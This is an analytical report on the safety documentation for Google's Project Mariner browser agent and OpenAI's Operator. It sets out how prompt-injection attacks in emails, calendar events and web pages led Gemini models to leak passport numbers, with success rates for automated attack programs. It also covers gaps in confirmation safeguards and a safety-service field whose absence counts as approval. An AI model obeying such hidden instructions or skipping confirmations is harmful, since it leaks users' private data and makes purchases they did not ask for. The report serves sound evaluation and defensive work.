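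### The email test

Google explained its method in the post *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, linked to it on 29 January 2025 and credited it to Google DeepMind's Agentic AI Security Team.

The test involves a hypothetical assistant that can read and send the user's email. Google makes up a conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails the private information to the attacker. The attacker never sees the conversation, so one email has to work on many conversations, which is harder than provoking a bad answer.

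Google automated the attacks with three programs that draft an email, check how the model responds and redraft it. Actor Critic and Beam Search use the model's probability scores to judge whether a draft is getting closer to success. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only the text of the model's replies, so it is closest to what an ordinary outsider could do.

Google published no success rates in January. It did write that it expected no single defense to solve the problem.

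### Eight defenses and an attacker who knows about them

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi and colleagues, 2025), published in May, reported the rates and added a second scenario, in which the attacker shares a calendar event with the user. The user asks for a summary of the invitation, and the attack succeeds if the model copies the private detail into the event's description, where the attacker can read it. The researchers varied the information the attacker wanted (a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token) and tested each scenario on 500 examples.

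The tests started with a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no defenses against prompt injection. In every setting, at least one of the three programs found an attack that worked on more than 70% of the examples. TAP's success rate was nearly 100% in almost every setting. A highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smaller and faster version, cost less than $10 to create.

The researchers then tried eight defenses. Four changed the prompt, for example by marking the retrieved text as untrusted, and four tried to detect the attack, for example by having a second model check the response. They first tested the defenses against static attacks, which the programs had prepared against the undefended model. Three of the four prompt changes barely helped. One detector, which flags improbable text, let through more than 90% of the best attack's attempts, even at a setting that wrongly flagged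 1% of harmless text.

The fourth prompt change, a warning after the retrieved text telling the model not to reveal the user's private information, worked much better. But Shi and colleagues pointed out that users sometimes want a model to share private information with someone they trust. A browser agent often has to do this, such as when it enters a home address for a grocery order or submits a résumé with a job application.

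The researchers then let the attacker adapt by running the three attack programs against the model with each defense switched on. In 16 of the 24 pairings of defense and attack, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one, and in the other eight it did worse. They suspect that some defenses confused the programs' search without making the model safer, so a more patient attacker might have at least matched the static attack in some of those eight.

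Google DeepMind rightly concluded in its post that testing a defense only against static attacks gives "a false sense of security", and acknowledged that no model is completely immune.

### What the training changed

Google's main defense was adversarial training. The researchers generated realistic conversations, inserted thousands of attacks that had worked, and paired each one with a response that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. They included the email tool but not the calendar tool, to check whether the training also helped with a tool it had not covered.

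These are the success rates that Shi and colleagues reported for stealing a passport number, using adaptive attacks on the Flash versions with no other protection:

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
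| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The researchers summarized this as a reduction of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points across the six rows, from 89.4% to 42.1%. In relative terms, the rate fell by slightly more than half.

But an attacker can pick the best of the three attacks, which succeeds against Gemini 2.5 in 53.6% of attempts by email and 94.6% through the calendar. That attack, TAP, also needs the least access to the model. In the email scenario, preparing it took 2,160 queries against the trained model, fewer than the 2,700 it took against the old one.

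The calendar result is the more worrying of the two for Project Mariner. The model hadn't trained with the calendar tool, and there the training helped a great deal against two of the attacks but hardly at all against TAP. Mariner worked by clicking and typing on any website, which is less like email than a calendar is.

Google published more results on 17 June 2025, four weeks after subscribers got access, in its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models. They covered only the email scenario, again with 500 test cases, but added the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rates against Pro were 61.4% for Actor Critic, 63.8% for Beam Search and 30.8% for TAP. Google wrote that Pro was still less resilient than Flash because its greater abilities limited what the training could achieve.

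The report also lists slightly different rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash, such as 67.2% for Beam Search, compared with 74.8% in the paper. The figures presumably come from separate runs, and the gap suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

Google's May 2025 claim that the model family was its most secure to date was true, but the family still handed over the passport number in more than half of the tests. The results also cast doubt on the word "prevents" in Google's December 2024 announcement, because Mariner ran on Gemini 2.0 then. Mariner had protections that the test model lacked, so it probably failed less often than the table suggests.

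### Ten attacked tasks

Project Mariner could run ten tasks at once. The published rates allow a rough estimate of how this affects the risk, assuming that all ten tasks encounter an injection as effective as the best email attack, that the agent is exactly as vulnerable as the bare Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that the outcomes are independent, so one hijacked task makes another no more or less likely.

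Each task then escapes with probability 1 − 0.536 = 0.464, and all ten escape with probability 0.464¹⁰, or about 0.0005. The attacker therefore has about a 99.95% chance of hijacking at least one. For Beam Search, the attack that the training handled best in the email scenario, that chance is 1 − 0.958¹⁰, or about 35%.

Assuming the attacks are independent favors the attacker. The same model faces all ten, and if they share the same text, they may tend to work or fail together. If they always all worked or all failed, the chance that at least one works would drop back to 53.6%. The real chance is probably between that and the figure for independent attacks.

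Hardly anyone would encounter ten attacks in a row. If, for illustration, one task in a hundred contained an attack, the chance of at least one hijacking in ten tasks would be about 5%. Google published no estimate of how often users encounter injections, so a subscriber could not have done this calculation with real figures. To keep the chance at 5% when all ten tasks are attacked, the success rate per attack would have to be around 0.5%. Halving the rate from nearly 100% is a research achievement, but it makes little difference to a user whose agent faces several attacks.

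### Where the tests resembled Mariner

The tests come closest to the uses on Mariner's product page when the agent reads the user's email. They covered that half of the page's furniture-order task, using an invented inbox and invented private details in place of a logged-in account.

In the tests published by May 2025, the hidden instructions were in emails and calendar events, not on live websites, and a secret could leak only through one particular function, such as sending an email. An agent in a browser can leak information in many more ways, such as typing an address into a form, posting it as a comment or putting it in a message to a seller. Each new page also gives an attacker another chance.

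The published tests also did not use screenshots. A function returned the email to the model as text, whereas Mariner's model had to find the text in a picture of a page, among adverts, buttons and pop-ups. Reading from a picture might make attacks easier, since an attacker can make an instruction look like a browser warning, or harder, since the model may misread small type, but Google's results don't show which.

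Every test was also a single request, so the tests don't cover ten tasks running in parallel, or a long task in which a hijacked early step causes trouble twenty clicks later. Shi and colleagues had modeled attacks aimed at financial transactions but left out those results on the grounds that the reported ones were representative. That was a reasonable way to keep a research paper short, but it meant the published results didn't cover purchases, which Google was advertising that its agent could make.

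### What OpenAI published about Operator

OpenAI faced a similar problem four months before Mariner's paid launch, when it released its browser agent Operator to a limited group of paying ChatGPT subscribers as a "research preview" on 23 January 2025. The same day, it published the *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which it organized around harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and attacks by websites. Google's October 2025 list of risks is nearly the same.

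| What OpenAI tested | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes with no safeguards | 100 typical requests | 13 errors, of which 5 were hard to reverse or possibly severe |
| Asking before risky actions | 607 tasks in 20 categories | Asked in 92% of the cases that needed it |
| Resisting injections, model only | 31 scenarios | Susceptible in 62% with no mitigations, 47% with prompting alone, 23% in the final model |
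| Detecting injections with a separate monitor | 77 attempts | Caught 99% |
| Refusing harmful tasks, such as buying illicit items | Not given | Refused 97% |
| Refusing high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions | Not given | Refused 94% |

The first row contains the kind of detail that Google had summarized as "not always accurate". OpenAI listed the five serious errors, including an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date and the wrong item in a food order. It estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

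Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so it went ahead without asking in about one case in 12. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten such cases is 57%. Google never published a comparable figure for Project Mariner, whose users relied on the same safeguard.

OpenAI also described a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sites such as email services when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. By contrast, Mariner's tasks had moved to the background by May.

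The injection test was much weaker than Google's, though. It used 31 scenarios, fixed in advance, that had fooled older versions of OpenAI's own model, so it was the kind of static test Google DeepMind warned about. OpenAI's 23% can't be compared with Google's 53.6%, because only Google's attackers could keep improving their attempts. With so few scenarios, one more failure changes the score by about three points. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one to be concerning, which the monitor caught, but readers have to take its word for this.

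The monitor's 99% detection rate is also less reliable than it looks. After testers found new attacks during one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the rate from 79% to 99% within a day. Although the quick fix is impressive, the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks in the test until somebody found them. However, it rarely interrupted ordinary work, raising 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

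In the card, OpenAI did not report how often its outside testers, who came from 20 countries, succeeded. It acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst cases because it had told them to avoid causing real harm. It gave no success rate for a new attack against all the safeguards working together. It reported how often Operator failed to ask for confirmation, but not how often Operator asked needlessly. It also didn't list the websites that were blocked or that triggered watch mode, or explain what happens to the screenshots of a user's accounts.

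Willison wrote at launch that he was skeptical of the injection safeguards and expected new attacks to succeed once more people tried. He advised starting a fresh session for each task, so that the agent would not still be signed in to sites from the last one. This would also have been good advice for Mariner's subscribers.

OpenAI also repeated the confirmation test when it replaced the model inside Operator with one based on o3. It reported that the new model asked for confirmation in 94% of cases, including every financial transaction in the set. In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator's browser with other tools in a new product and published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025).

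This weakens the argument that the "research prototype" label excused Google from documenting Mariner. Operator was also a preview, with few users and a model that OpenAI admitted was at an early stage.

### Does testing the model cover the product?

Google could reply that it had tested the part that mattered, the Gemini model that Project Mariner shared with many other Google products. Prompt injection exploits a confusion inside the model, so improving the model protects every product built on it. One thorough test of Gemini might then be more useful than a dozen thin tests of separate products. The test was also deliberately harsh, because Shi and colleagues measured the model without the protections that real products add. The published rates would therefore be a ceiling on what users face.

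This is a strong reply, because the confusion is in the model and Google's adaptive attacks were a more serious test than OpenAI's test on 31 old failures. If the May version of Mariner ran on Gemini 2.5, it was probably harder to hijack than the December version. But the reply depends on results carrying over from one setting to another, and Google's own figures show that they often don't.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had the adversarial training, yet Beam Search succeeded against Flash 4.2% of the time and against Pro 63.8% of the time. TAP succeeded against Flash in 53.6% of the email tests and 94.6% of the calendar tests. So there is no single Gemini 2.5 rate that could be applied to a product. Mariner ran on its own action-tuned model, and Google had published no rate for it by the time subscribers got access.

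The rates from the email tests would be an upper limit for Mariner only if the product added protections without adding new ways to be attacked. Mariner's confirmations would have stopped some hijacked purchases, but it could also encounter malicious text anywhere on the web and take a much broader set of actions than sending an email. The email rates might therefore be too high or too low for Mariner.

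Google's security teams did not treat the model as sufficient either. In the May post, Google DeepMind called for several layers of protection, including checks on a model's inputs and outputs. Three weeks later, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (Google, 2025) described the layers around the model, but only for the Gemini app and Workspace. Mariner's launch posts gave subscribers no equivalent description. In a later post on Workspace, Google again presented the work as ongoing, describing indirect prompt injection as not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

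Google had already published the model's rates and described the three attacks. It might also have worried that a rate for Mariner would help attackers, but that would be a weak reason to withhold one.

Google already had software that writes attacks, adapts them and counts the successes, and could have used it to test a copy of Mariner with a dummy inbox and a mock shop. It may have done so privately. In May 2025, the closest thing to a Mariner test that subscribers could read was a paper about stealing passport numbers from a simulated inbox. In October, Google published a card with safety information for the computer-use model it sold to developers.

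## What the help page, terms and privacy notice told subscribers

Google gave Project Mariner's subscribers some safety information, mostly on the help page, *How to use Project Mariner*. In the copy from 9 March 2026, Google described three safeguards, admitted that they could fail and told users to supervise the agent, none of which it had done in the launch posts.

The safety text is at the bottom of the page, though. The instructions for starting a first task are near the top, with booking a flight as the example, so a subscriber could stop reading long before the warning.

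### Three safeguards and their triggers

User confirmation applies to "certain tasks that could have significant consequences". Google gave two examples, accepting terms of service and finalizing a financial transaction, whereas in December 2024 it had named only purchases. The new example may mean that Google had loosened its rules, because Data Phoenix had reported that Google barred the December agent from accepting terms at all. If so, replacing the ban with a request for approval was probably sensible, since many shops won't complete an order until the customer accepts their terms, but it relies on the user reading them.

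Prohibited task recognition is supposed to make the agent refuse some of users' harmful requests, including some that break Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. Google gave no examples, so a reader can't tell whether the agent would refuse to post fake restaurant reviews.

Take-over mode hands the browser to the user for "specific types of sensitive information (such as passwords or payment details)", and on certain websites that Google did not name. This mostly settles the confusion in the December coverage over whether the agent could enter card numbers, though some doubt remains because Google wrote that the agent "may" pause.

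The other descriptions are just as cautious. The confirmation mechanism "aims to request" approval, and the refusals are "intended to help". Google could hardly promise more, because the system depends on a model's judgment. Its examples of what triggers a confirmation may also be incomplete, since they don't include access to personal information, which TestingCatalog had seen trigger one in June 2025. Either Google had cut back on the requests by March 2026 or it left some out of its examples.

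### What Google admitted and what it asked of users

Google wrote that the safeguards "may not always function as anticipated" and that the agent might not always ask for confirmation or recognize a prohibited task. This was the most useful thing Google told subscribers about risk, because it meant they could not assume all was well just because the agent had not asked for confirmation.

The help page has no failure rates or test results, and it doesn't mention any testers outside Google. Its wording would fit an agent that skips one confirmation in ten or one in ten thousand, and a sensible person would use those two agents very differently.

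Google asked users to supervise the agent closely "where appropriate" and gave three such situations: important tasks, websites where the user is logged in with sensitive access or data, and actions that could have bad consequences. It told users to be ready to press "pause" or "cancel", and said the safety features are "not a substitute for your active oversight".

The instruction is reasonable, and people are more likely to follow it because it is limited to risky tasks. But those tasks include much of what Google was promoting. On its product page, Google DeepMind showed the agent going through an inbox and a Google Drive, and described one example as freeing up time to do other things. Subscribers who followed the help page would have had to watch the agent while it read their email, so they would not have had that time free.

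The buttons also can't reverse the agent's last step, only stop its next one, and Google didn't mention this limit. Once an airline has taken the payment, "cancel" ends the task but doesn't cancel the ticket. Users can replay a finished task step by step, which would help them explain a mistake to the airline, but to prevent the mistake they would have to notice it before the agent acts.

### Prompt injection is missing

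The help page doesn't mention prompt injection, phishing or scams, although Google had warned in December 2024 about instructions hidden in emails, documents and websites. It does cover misuse by the agent's own user, which Google had not mentioned in December.

This weakens the advice on supervision, because a supervisor needs to know what to look for. Someone watching for honest mistakes will check the date and the price, while someone who knows about injection will also press "pause" if the agent opens their inbox halfway through a flight search. Google's three situations for close supervision also miss the obvious case of reading product reviews, which isn't important and doesn't require logging in, but exposes the agent to text written by strangers.

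Google didn't explain on the help page whether tasks share sign-ins or how long a sign-in lasts. If tasks do share them, an agent reading reviews might be able to reach an inbox that the user opened for something else. If each task has its own browser and the sign-in ends with the task, the advice about logged-in websites probably covers the serious cases. An agent that isn't signed in to anything has little to steal, so the worst result of a hijacked research task is probably a bad recommendation.

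The help page ends with a link to advice on using Project Mariner responsibly, which is where an explanation of prompt injection would belong. Searches turn up no copy of that advice, so it falls under what Staufer and colleagues call "None found". Google may have explained the risk well there, but subscribers would have had to reach the end of the help page and click the link to read it. One sentence in the safety text would have been enough to warn them that a website or email may contain instructions meant to trick the agent, and that they should stop it if it does something they didn't ask for.

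### Booking the flight

The help page asks for a detailed description of the task, then gives the sample request "Book me a flight from SF to Singapore next Friday on Google Flights." The sample doesn't include a budget, a return date or the number of travelers. The date is also ambiguous, since "next Friday" in a request made on a Monday could mean four days away or eleven.

The help page has no walk-through of the booking, so the steps below follow an ordinary online purchase.

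| Step | Safeguard that should act | What the user has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The user types the request | Prohibited task recognition, which has nothing to refuse here | Whether the request gives the exact date, the budget and the return |
| The agent searches Google Flights | None | The date and the number of passengers |
| The agent picks a flight | None | Price, stops, baggage and refund rules |
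| The agent moves to the seller's website | Possibly take-over mode, if Google counts it among the "certain websites" | Whether the seller is genuine |
| Signing in to an airline account | Take-over mode, for the password | Whether signing in is necessary at all |
| Entering the traveler's details | Unclear, since Google's examples don't include passports | The spelling of the name and the passport number |
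| Accepting the airline's terms | User confirmation | The rules on changes and refunds |
| Entering the card number | Take-over mode | Whether the agent has actually paused |
| Paying | User confirmation | Name, date, route and total price |

The safeguards come mostly near the end of a booking, but the agent makes its most important decisions earlier, when it searches for and chooses a flight, and no safeguard applies there. If it picks the wrong Friday, the error reaches the payment page, where the user has one chance to catch it. The user should read that page assuming that nothing on it has been checked.

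If the user signs in to an airline account that already stores a card, nobody has to type payment details, so the task may not pause for take-over mode at that step. The final confirmation would then be the only safeguard before the airline charges the card.

The passport number is a less obvious problem. The agent might pause the task to ask for it. The user then opens the task under "Needs attention", types the number in a text box and clicks "Submit". That answer is presumably part of the conversation, and Google trained its models on conversations by default. Clicking "Take over" and typing the number straight into the airline's form would be safer, but the help page doesn't explain the difference.

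### Ten tickets at once

Suppose a subscriber is organizing a wedding in Singapore and starts ten of these tasks, one for each guest flying from San Francisco. All ten agents search for and choose flights at about the same time, and these steps have no safeguards. If the subscriber divides their attention equally, each agent works unwatched 90% of the time.

The agent then pauses up to four times per booking, for sign-in, terms, card details and payment, or up to 40 times in all. At a minute each, that is 40 minutes of clicking and typing. The agent resumes as soon as the subscriber answers, so each task starts running again just as the subscriber turns to the next guest. The approvals look almost identical, so it would be easy to approve a ticket in the wrong cousin's name. Meanwhile, fares may change and airline websites may time out.

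Google's Chrome extension, *Project Mariner Companion*, alerts the user when a task needs attention. Its Chrome Web Store listing showed 20,000 users, so a fair number of subscribers probably had these alerts, although Google mentioned the extension on the help page only as a way to teach the agent tasks. The alerts are useful for the 40 pauses, but they can't help with the failure Google warned about, in which the agent should pause and doesn't, because nothing then triggers an alert.

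If Project Mariner asked for approval 92% of the time, as the first version of Operator did, and its failures were independent, it would skip at least one of the two approvals for a ticket about 15% of the time. For ten tickets, which need 20 approvals, it would skip at least one about 81% of the time (1 − 0.92²⁰). It would have to ask about 99.7% of the time to bring that down to 5%. The 81% probably overstates the danger, because an agent is likely to be more careful about payments than about terms.

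The sensible approach is to let all ten agents search and then finish the purchases one at a time. That would fit both the ten-task limit and the duty of close supervision, and Google could have recommended it in a sentence.

### Training, review and retention

Google warned in the privacy section of the help page that it might review users' conversations and browsing data and use them to improve its AI. By default it trained on conversations but not on screen captures or other page content. Users could change either default with a check box in the settings.

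Google got the default for screens right, because a screen capture of an inbox contains messages from people who never agreed to have them used for training. But the help page didn't define "conversations." The agent writes a list of its steps as it works, and a line such as "found the bed frame order, delivery to 14 Elm Street" would repeat information from the website. If Google counted those lists as conversations, some website content could still enter the training data.

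The check boxes determined which data Google included in training. It is unclear whether clearing them also stopped Google from reviewing the data, because Google mentioned review separately in the same section and didn't say that the boxes applied to it.

The help page also didn't explain who did the reviewing or how long Google kept the data. It linked to a separate Project Mariner Privacy Notice for those answers, but searches turn up no copy of that either. Under Google's *Privacy Notice* for another group of its experimental tools, at labs.google/fx, human reviewers read and annotate users' interactions after Google has disconnected them from the user's account, and Google stores the history for up to 18 months by default. These terms may not have applied to Project Mariner, but "reviewed" on its help page probably meant review by people too.

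In the Chrome extension's listing, Google declared that the extension handled personally identifiable information, user activity and website content, and that Google did not sell this data to third parties outside approved uses. This doesn't conflict with the training default, since Google could collect page content without training on it. But a subscriber who saw only the check boxes might easily have assumed that Google wasn't collecting page content at all.

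In June 2025, TestingCatalog noticed a setting that controlled whether screenshots "can be stored or shared". That is broader than a choice about including them in training, so either the article described the setting loosely or Google later narrowed it.

### Sharing a task

Users could share a recording of a task through a link, and anyone with the link could open it. Google offered no way to restrict access to particular people. The recording showed every step except those where the user took over, which appeared as a blank screen. Users could turn off the link at any time.

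Google put a clear warning above these instructions, telling users to check first that the playback contained no private or sensitive data. This is good advice for a finished task, but it doesn't work for one that is still running, because the link automatically adds later steps that users couldn't have checked.

Suppose the wedding organizer shares the link while the agent is still comparing flights, so that a guest can see the options. If the agent goes on to book the ticket, the same link could show the guest's full name and the airline's booking reference. On many airlines' websites, those two details are enough to change or cancel a booking. The blank screen hides the password and card number the user typed, but it wouldn't hide the confirmation page, which appears after the agent has taken control again.

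### Personal accounts and company accounts

The help page required users to be in the United States, be at least 18 and subscribe to Google AI Ultra with a personal Google Account. A copy of another help page, from 15 March 2026, seems to contradict this. It listed Project Mariner among the tools available to Workspace customers, but referred them for details to *How to use Project Mariner*, which limited access to personal accounts.

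The explanation is almost certainly that Google sold two plans and wrote the Project Mariner page for only one of them. The consumer plan did need a personal account, as Google confirmed on its membership page. The business version of Ultra, on sale from 26 June 2025, also included Project Mariner. The Workspace page limits the agent to "AI Ultra Access" subscribers, presumably those licensed for that version. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* rules out work and school accounts for a different agent, which shows that Google could be explicit when it wanted to exclude employers. So companies could use Project Mariner, and the help page was wrong for them.

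The error mattered because an employee who concluded that the page didn't apply to them had no reason to read on to the safety text. Employees were also under different privacy terms from the ones they were used to. In the June 2025 announcement, Google reminded customers that people do not review their content in the main Workspace services, and that Google does not train models on it outside the customer's organization without permission. Those terms didn't cover Project Mariner, and on the Workspace page Google warned that it might use interactions with the agent to train models. A client's email could therefore have one set of protections while an employee read it in Gmail and another once the agent opened it. The training default for page content would have reduced this difference if it applied to company accounts.

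Zenity's *A new landing spot for AI agents* had raised a similar concern about Project Mariner. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its reasoning is sound. Employees already work in a browser, so they can adopt a browser agent without learning anything new, and the agent may then act on sensitive company data.

Google did warn companies' IT administrators. Kwon (2025), in *Push what’s possible with Google AI Ultra for Business*, told them that they could manage Project Mariner separately and evaluate its "unique terms of use". But the agent was on by default for everyone except primary and secondary schools, so a company that bought licenses had it enabled unless an administrator switched it off, which they could do for individuals, groups or departments.

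Subscribers would have found it hard to work out which terms they were evaluating. Kwon placed Project Mariner under the general Google Terms of Service in a footnote, while Google said on the Workspace page that the product had its own terms. Both can be true if Google added special terms to the general ones, as companies often do for experimental products. The help page links to the "legal terms" without explaining them, and searches found no copy of any terms specific to Project Mariner.

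### How old the text was

The rule about personal accounts is weak evidence of the help page's age. It would have been accurate for every customer between 20 May 2025, when subscribers got access, and 26 June, when Google started selling the agent to companies. Google may have written the rule in those five weeks and never corrected it, but it could also have written it later with only the consumer plan in mind.

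Google probably didn't have a public help page for Project Mariner during the tester stage. The AI Agent Index listed the agent's documentation as "Unavailable" in December 2024, although the same entry omitted two safeguards that Google had announced.

Google most likely published some version of the help page at or soon after the May 2025 launch, because subscribers needed instructions for an unfamiliar product. But searches found no copy from before March 2026, so the warning that the safeguards might fail could have been there from the first day or added in the agent's last months.

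## October 2025: what developers were told through the Gemini API

On 7 October 2025 Google published a model card for the kind of model that ran Project Mariner. Google wrote the card for developers and didn't mention Mariner, but it is the closest thing to a published safety evaluation of the agent. It appeared 300 days after Google announced Mariner and 140 days after paying subscribers got access.

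### From "this summer" to 7 October

Google had said on 20 May, in a post on Gemini 2.5, that it was bringing Mariner's computer use to the Gemini API and to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, and would roll it out more broadly "this summer". At least six companies were already trying it, including Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents.

The public preview opened about two weeks after the end of summer, a minor delay that Google may have used for safety work. It is odder that Google released the detailed safety documents only with the developer version, when people outside the company had been using the agent for ten months.

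One explanation is that developers needed them more. Subscribers got a finished agent with Google's pauses and virtual machines already in place, while developers got a model that proposes clicks and had to build everything around it.

### "Versions of this model"

Google linked the model to Mariner in one sentence of the launch post, writing that "versions of this model" had been powering Mariner, as well as a software-testing agent and some features of AI Mode in Search. 9to5Google's *‘Gemini 2.5 Computer Use’ model enters preview with strong web, Android performance* opens by calling it the model "behind Project Mariner". heise's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use* refers to "variations of the model", which is safer because it is closer to Google's wording.

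The model in the card is probably not the one subscribers first used. Subscribers got Mariner in May 2025, and according to the card, Google built the computer-use model on the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unless Google was using that version before its release, Mariner started on a different model and switched later. Google didn't announce a change.

Mariner's version could also have received more safety training than the one Google sold to developers, or less. Google did not say whether Mariner ran behind the same safety checks as the developer version, but it probably had something similar, because it also paused before purchases.

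The card is therefore good evidence of what Google thought could go wrong with an agent like Mariner, but weak evidence of how often Mariner itself went wrong.

### Four safeguards around one click

Google described four safeguards that could apply when, for example, a developer's agent for ordering office supplies reaches the page with the "Place order" button.

Google trained the model to recognize high-stakes actions, such as buying something, downloading a file or sending a message for the user, and to obey a developer's instruction to ask before taking them. In the launch post, Google wrote that it had trained safety features into the model against all three of its main risks, which include prompt injection, and referred readers to the card for a description. But the only safety training described in the card concerns high-stakes actions. The model presumably inherited some resistance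 to injections from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had adversarial training.

The proposed click then goes to the per-step safety service, a separate system that checks each action before the developer's program carries it out. It can block actions that Google's policies prohibit and websites known for illegal or dangerous content, and it can require a person's approval for high-stakes actions. This is probably the most valuable of the four safeguards, because it can still stop an action after a hidden instruction has fooled the model.

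Google didn't explain how the service reaches its decisions, or whether it reads the whole page or only the proposed action. The service assesses one action at a time, so if a malicious supplier's page persuades the agent to order 400 chairs, only the last click looks unusual.

Google explained in the developer documentation that the service's decision arrives as a field attached to the proposed action, and that a missing field also means the action is allowed. Under the documented behavior, a program cannot tell an approved action from one whose decision was lost in transit.

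The service should require confirmation for a click on "Place order". The developer's program must then show the request to the end user, click only if the user agrees, and send an acknowledgement back to Google. Because the program writes the acknowledgement itself, Google probably can't easily tell a program that always sends one from a program that asks the user first. Google's main protection against this is its terms, which forbid developers to bypass the request.

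Google's documents also differ slightly on who has to approve. In the card, Google asked for confirmation "from a developer or user", while in the documentation it told developers to ask the end user. The documentation's rule is better because someone at the developer's office could easily approve a purchase without knowing what the customer wanted.

The last safeguard is the developer's own system instructions, standing rules that the model receives with every request. They are optional, but Google provided a long sample. Under the sample, the model should stop and ask before nine categories of action, including logging in to any account, sending any message, completing any purchase, downloading files and accepting terms or cookie banners. The model should also hand over to the user when it gets stuck.

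Under the sample rules, the model does all the preparation and asks for approval just before the final step. For the office supplies, it fills in the order and stops before the button. Users get fewer small questions and can see exactly what they are approving. But some harm can happen during the preparation. An attacker's page could get the agent to open a web address that contains the user's phone number, which would send the number to the attacker. The sample rules require approval before sending data to a third party, so the model would ask first if it treated opening the address as sending data.

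### What Google tested

Google listed four kinds of safety check in the card: automated and human evaluations during training, red teaming by specialist teams, "assurance evaluations" by people independent of the model's developers, and ethics and safety reviews before release. It gave no failure rates, attack success rates or other results for any of them, and it did not state the number of test cases or name any outside safety testers. Google wrote that results from some internal evaluations are "listed below", but the list that follows contains only risks and safeguards.

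These are the three risks in the card:

| Risk | Google's example | Safety figure in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks | Instructions hidden in a website, which the model may rely on while pursuing the user's goal | None |
| Mistakes in ordinary use | Clicking the wrong button or filling in the wrong form, possibly with an irreversible result | None |
| Releasing harmful or sensitive information | Hateful, illegal or personal content in the output | None |

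Google said it relied on the evaluations it had already reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That makes sense for hateful or illegal text, because extra training in clicking and scrolling probably doesn't change much about what the model will write. But it makes little sense for wrong clicks. Tests of Pro can't show how often the computer-use model skips a confirmation, because the training that taught it to ask for confirmation presumably came afterwards.

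Prompt injection is somewhere in between. In Google's June 2025 email tests, the most successful of three attacks worked against Pro 63.8% of the time. If the computer-use model relies on Pro's results, that is the closest available figure for its attack success rate. Its actual rate could be higher or lower, and Google published nothing more specific.

Google described its capability testing much more thoroughly. It published a separate document on its methods, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), which gives the sampling settings, the actions that testers disabled and the exact question human judges were asked. For two sets of web tasks, three people judged each attempt and the majority decided whether it succeeded. The organizers of one set, Online-Mind2Web, also validated Google's result, a success rate of 69.0%.

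The other set was WebVoyager, the benchmark on which Google had reported 83.5% for Mariner in December 2024. The new model scored 88.9%, about five points higher, but on a changed set of tasks. Google DeepMind had updated the dates in the tasks and removed those that were no longer possible, leaving 559 of the original 643. It warned that self-reported results on this benchmark are difficult to compare. Browserbase, running the same tasks for every company's model on the same day, measured 79.9% for Google's model, 71.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61.0% for OpenAI's. Browserbase had been one of Google's early partners, so it wasn't fully independent, but its figure for Google's model was nine points below Google's own.

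At 88.9%, the model failed about 62 of the 559 tasks, and Google again didn't describe any of the failures.

Google could have used the same method to test safety, by giving the model a few hundred tasks that end in a purchase or a sent email and having three people judge whether it asked first. OpenAI had published a similar test of Operator in January, using 607 tasks.

Google may well have been right to declare the model out of scope for its Frontier Safety Framework, since learning to use browsers and mobile apps probably adds little to the dangerous knowledge that Gemini 2.5 Pro already had. But Google's stated reason, that the model could only control browser and mobile interfaces, is weak, because a browser gives access to email, online banking and tools for writing and running code. A stronger argument would have been that the extra training didn't increase the abilities that the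 framework covers.

### What Google asked of developers

Google opened the documentation by warning that computer use, as a preview, may be "prone to errors and security vulnerabilities". It recommended close supervision for important tasks and told developers to avoid tasks involving critical decisions, sensitive data, or actions where serious errors can't be corrected.

That warning covers many of the uses Google was advertising to Mariner's subscribers, such as searching an inbox or booking a flight. Even the card for developers lists carrying out transactions for the user as a task the model is well suited to.

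The documentation also contains Google's most useful description of a failure. If a user wants to buy a Pixel phone and the model comes across a scam offering a free one for completing a survey, Google wrote, "there is some chance that the model will complete the survey". Google gave no figure, but anyone can understand the example and know what to watch for, which makes it much better than the "not always accurate" of December 2024.

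The recommended precautions are practical:

- Run the agent in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine or a browser profile with few permissions.
- Limit the websites it can visit. A list of banned sites is a start, and a list of permitted sites is safer.
- Filter text from users and check what goes in and out of the model for injected instructions.
- Log every screenshot, proposed action, safety decision and executed action.
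- Start each task from a clean, known state where possible, because unexpected pop-ups can confuse the model.

Google warned that filtering text doesn't replace an isolated environment, which is good advice. If an attack gets through, the isolation limits the damage.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March 2026, set out developers' legal duties. A section on "agentic services" makes them "solely responsible" for what the agent does. They are also responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose, authorizing its access to data, and supervising it in live use. They must not "automatically bypass" requests for human confirmation. A more general rule bans using the API for clinical practice or medical advice.

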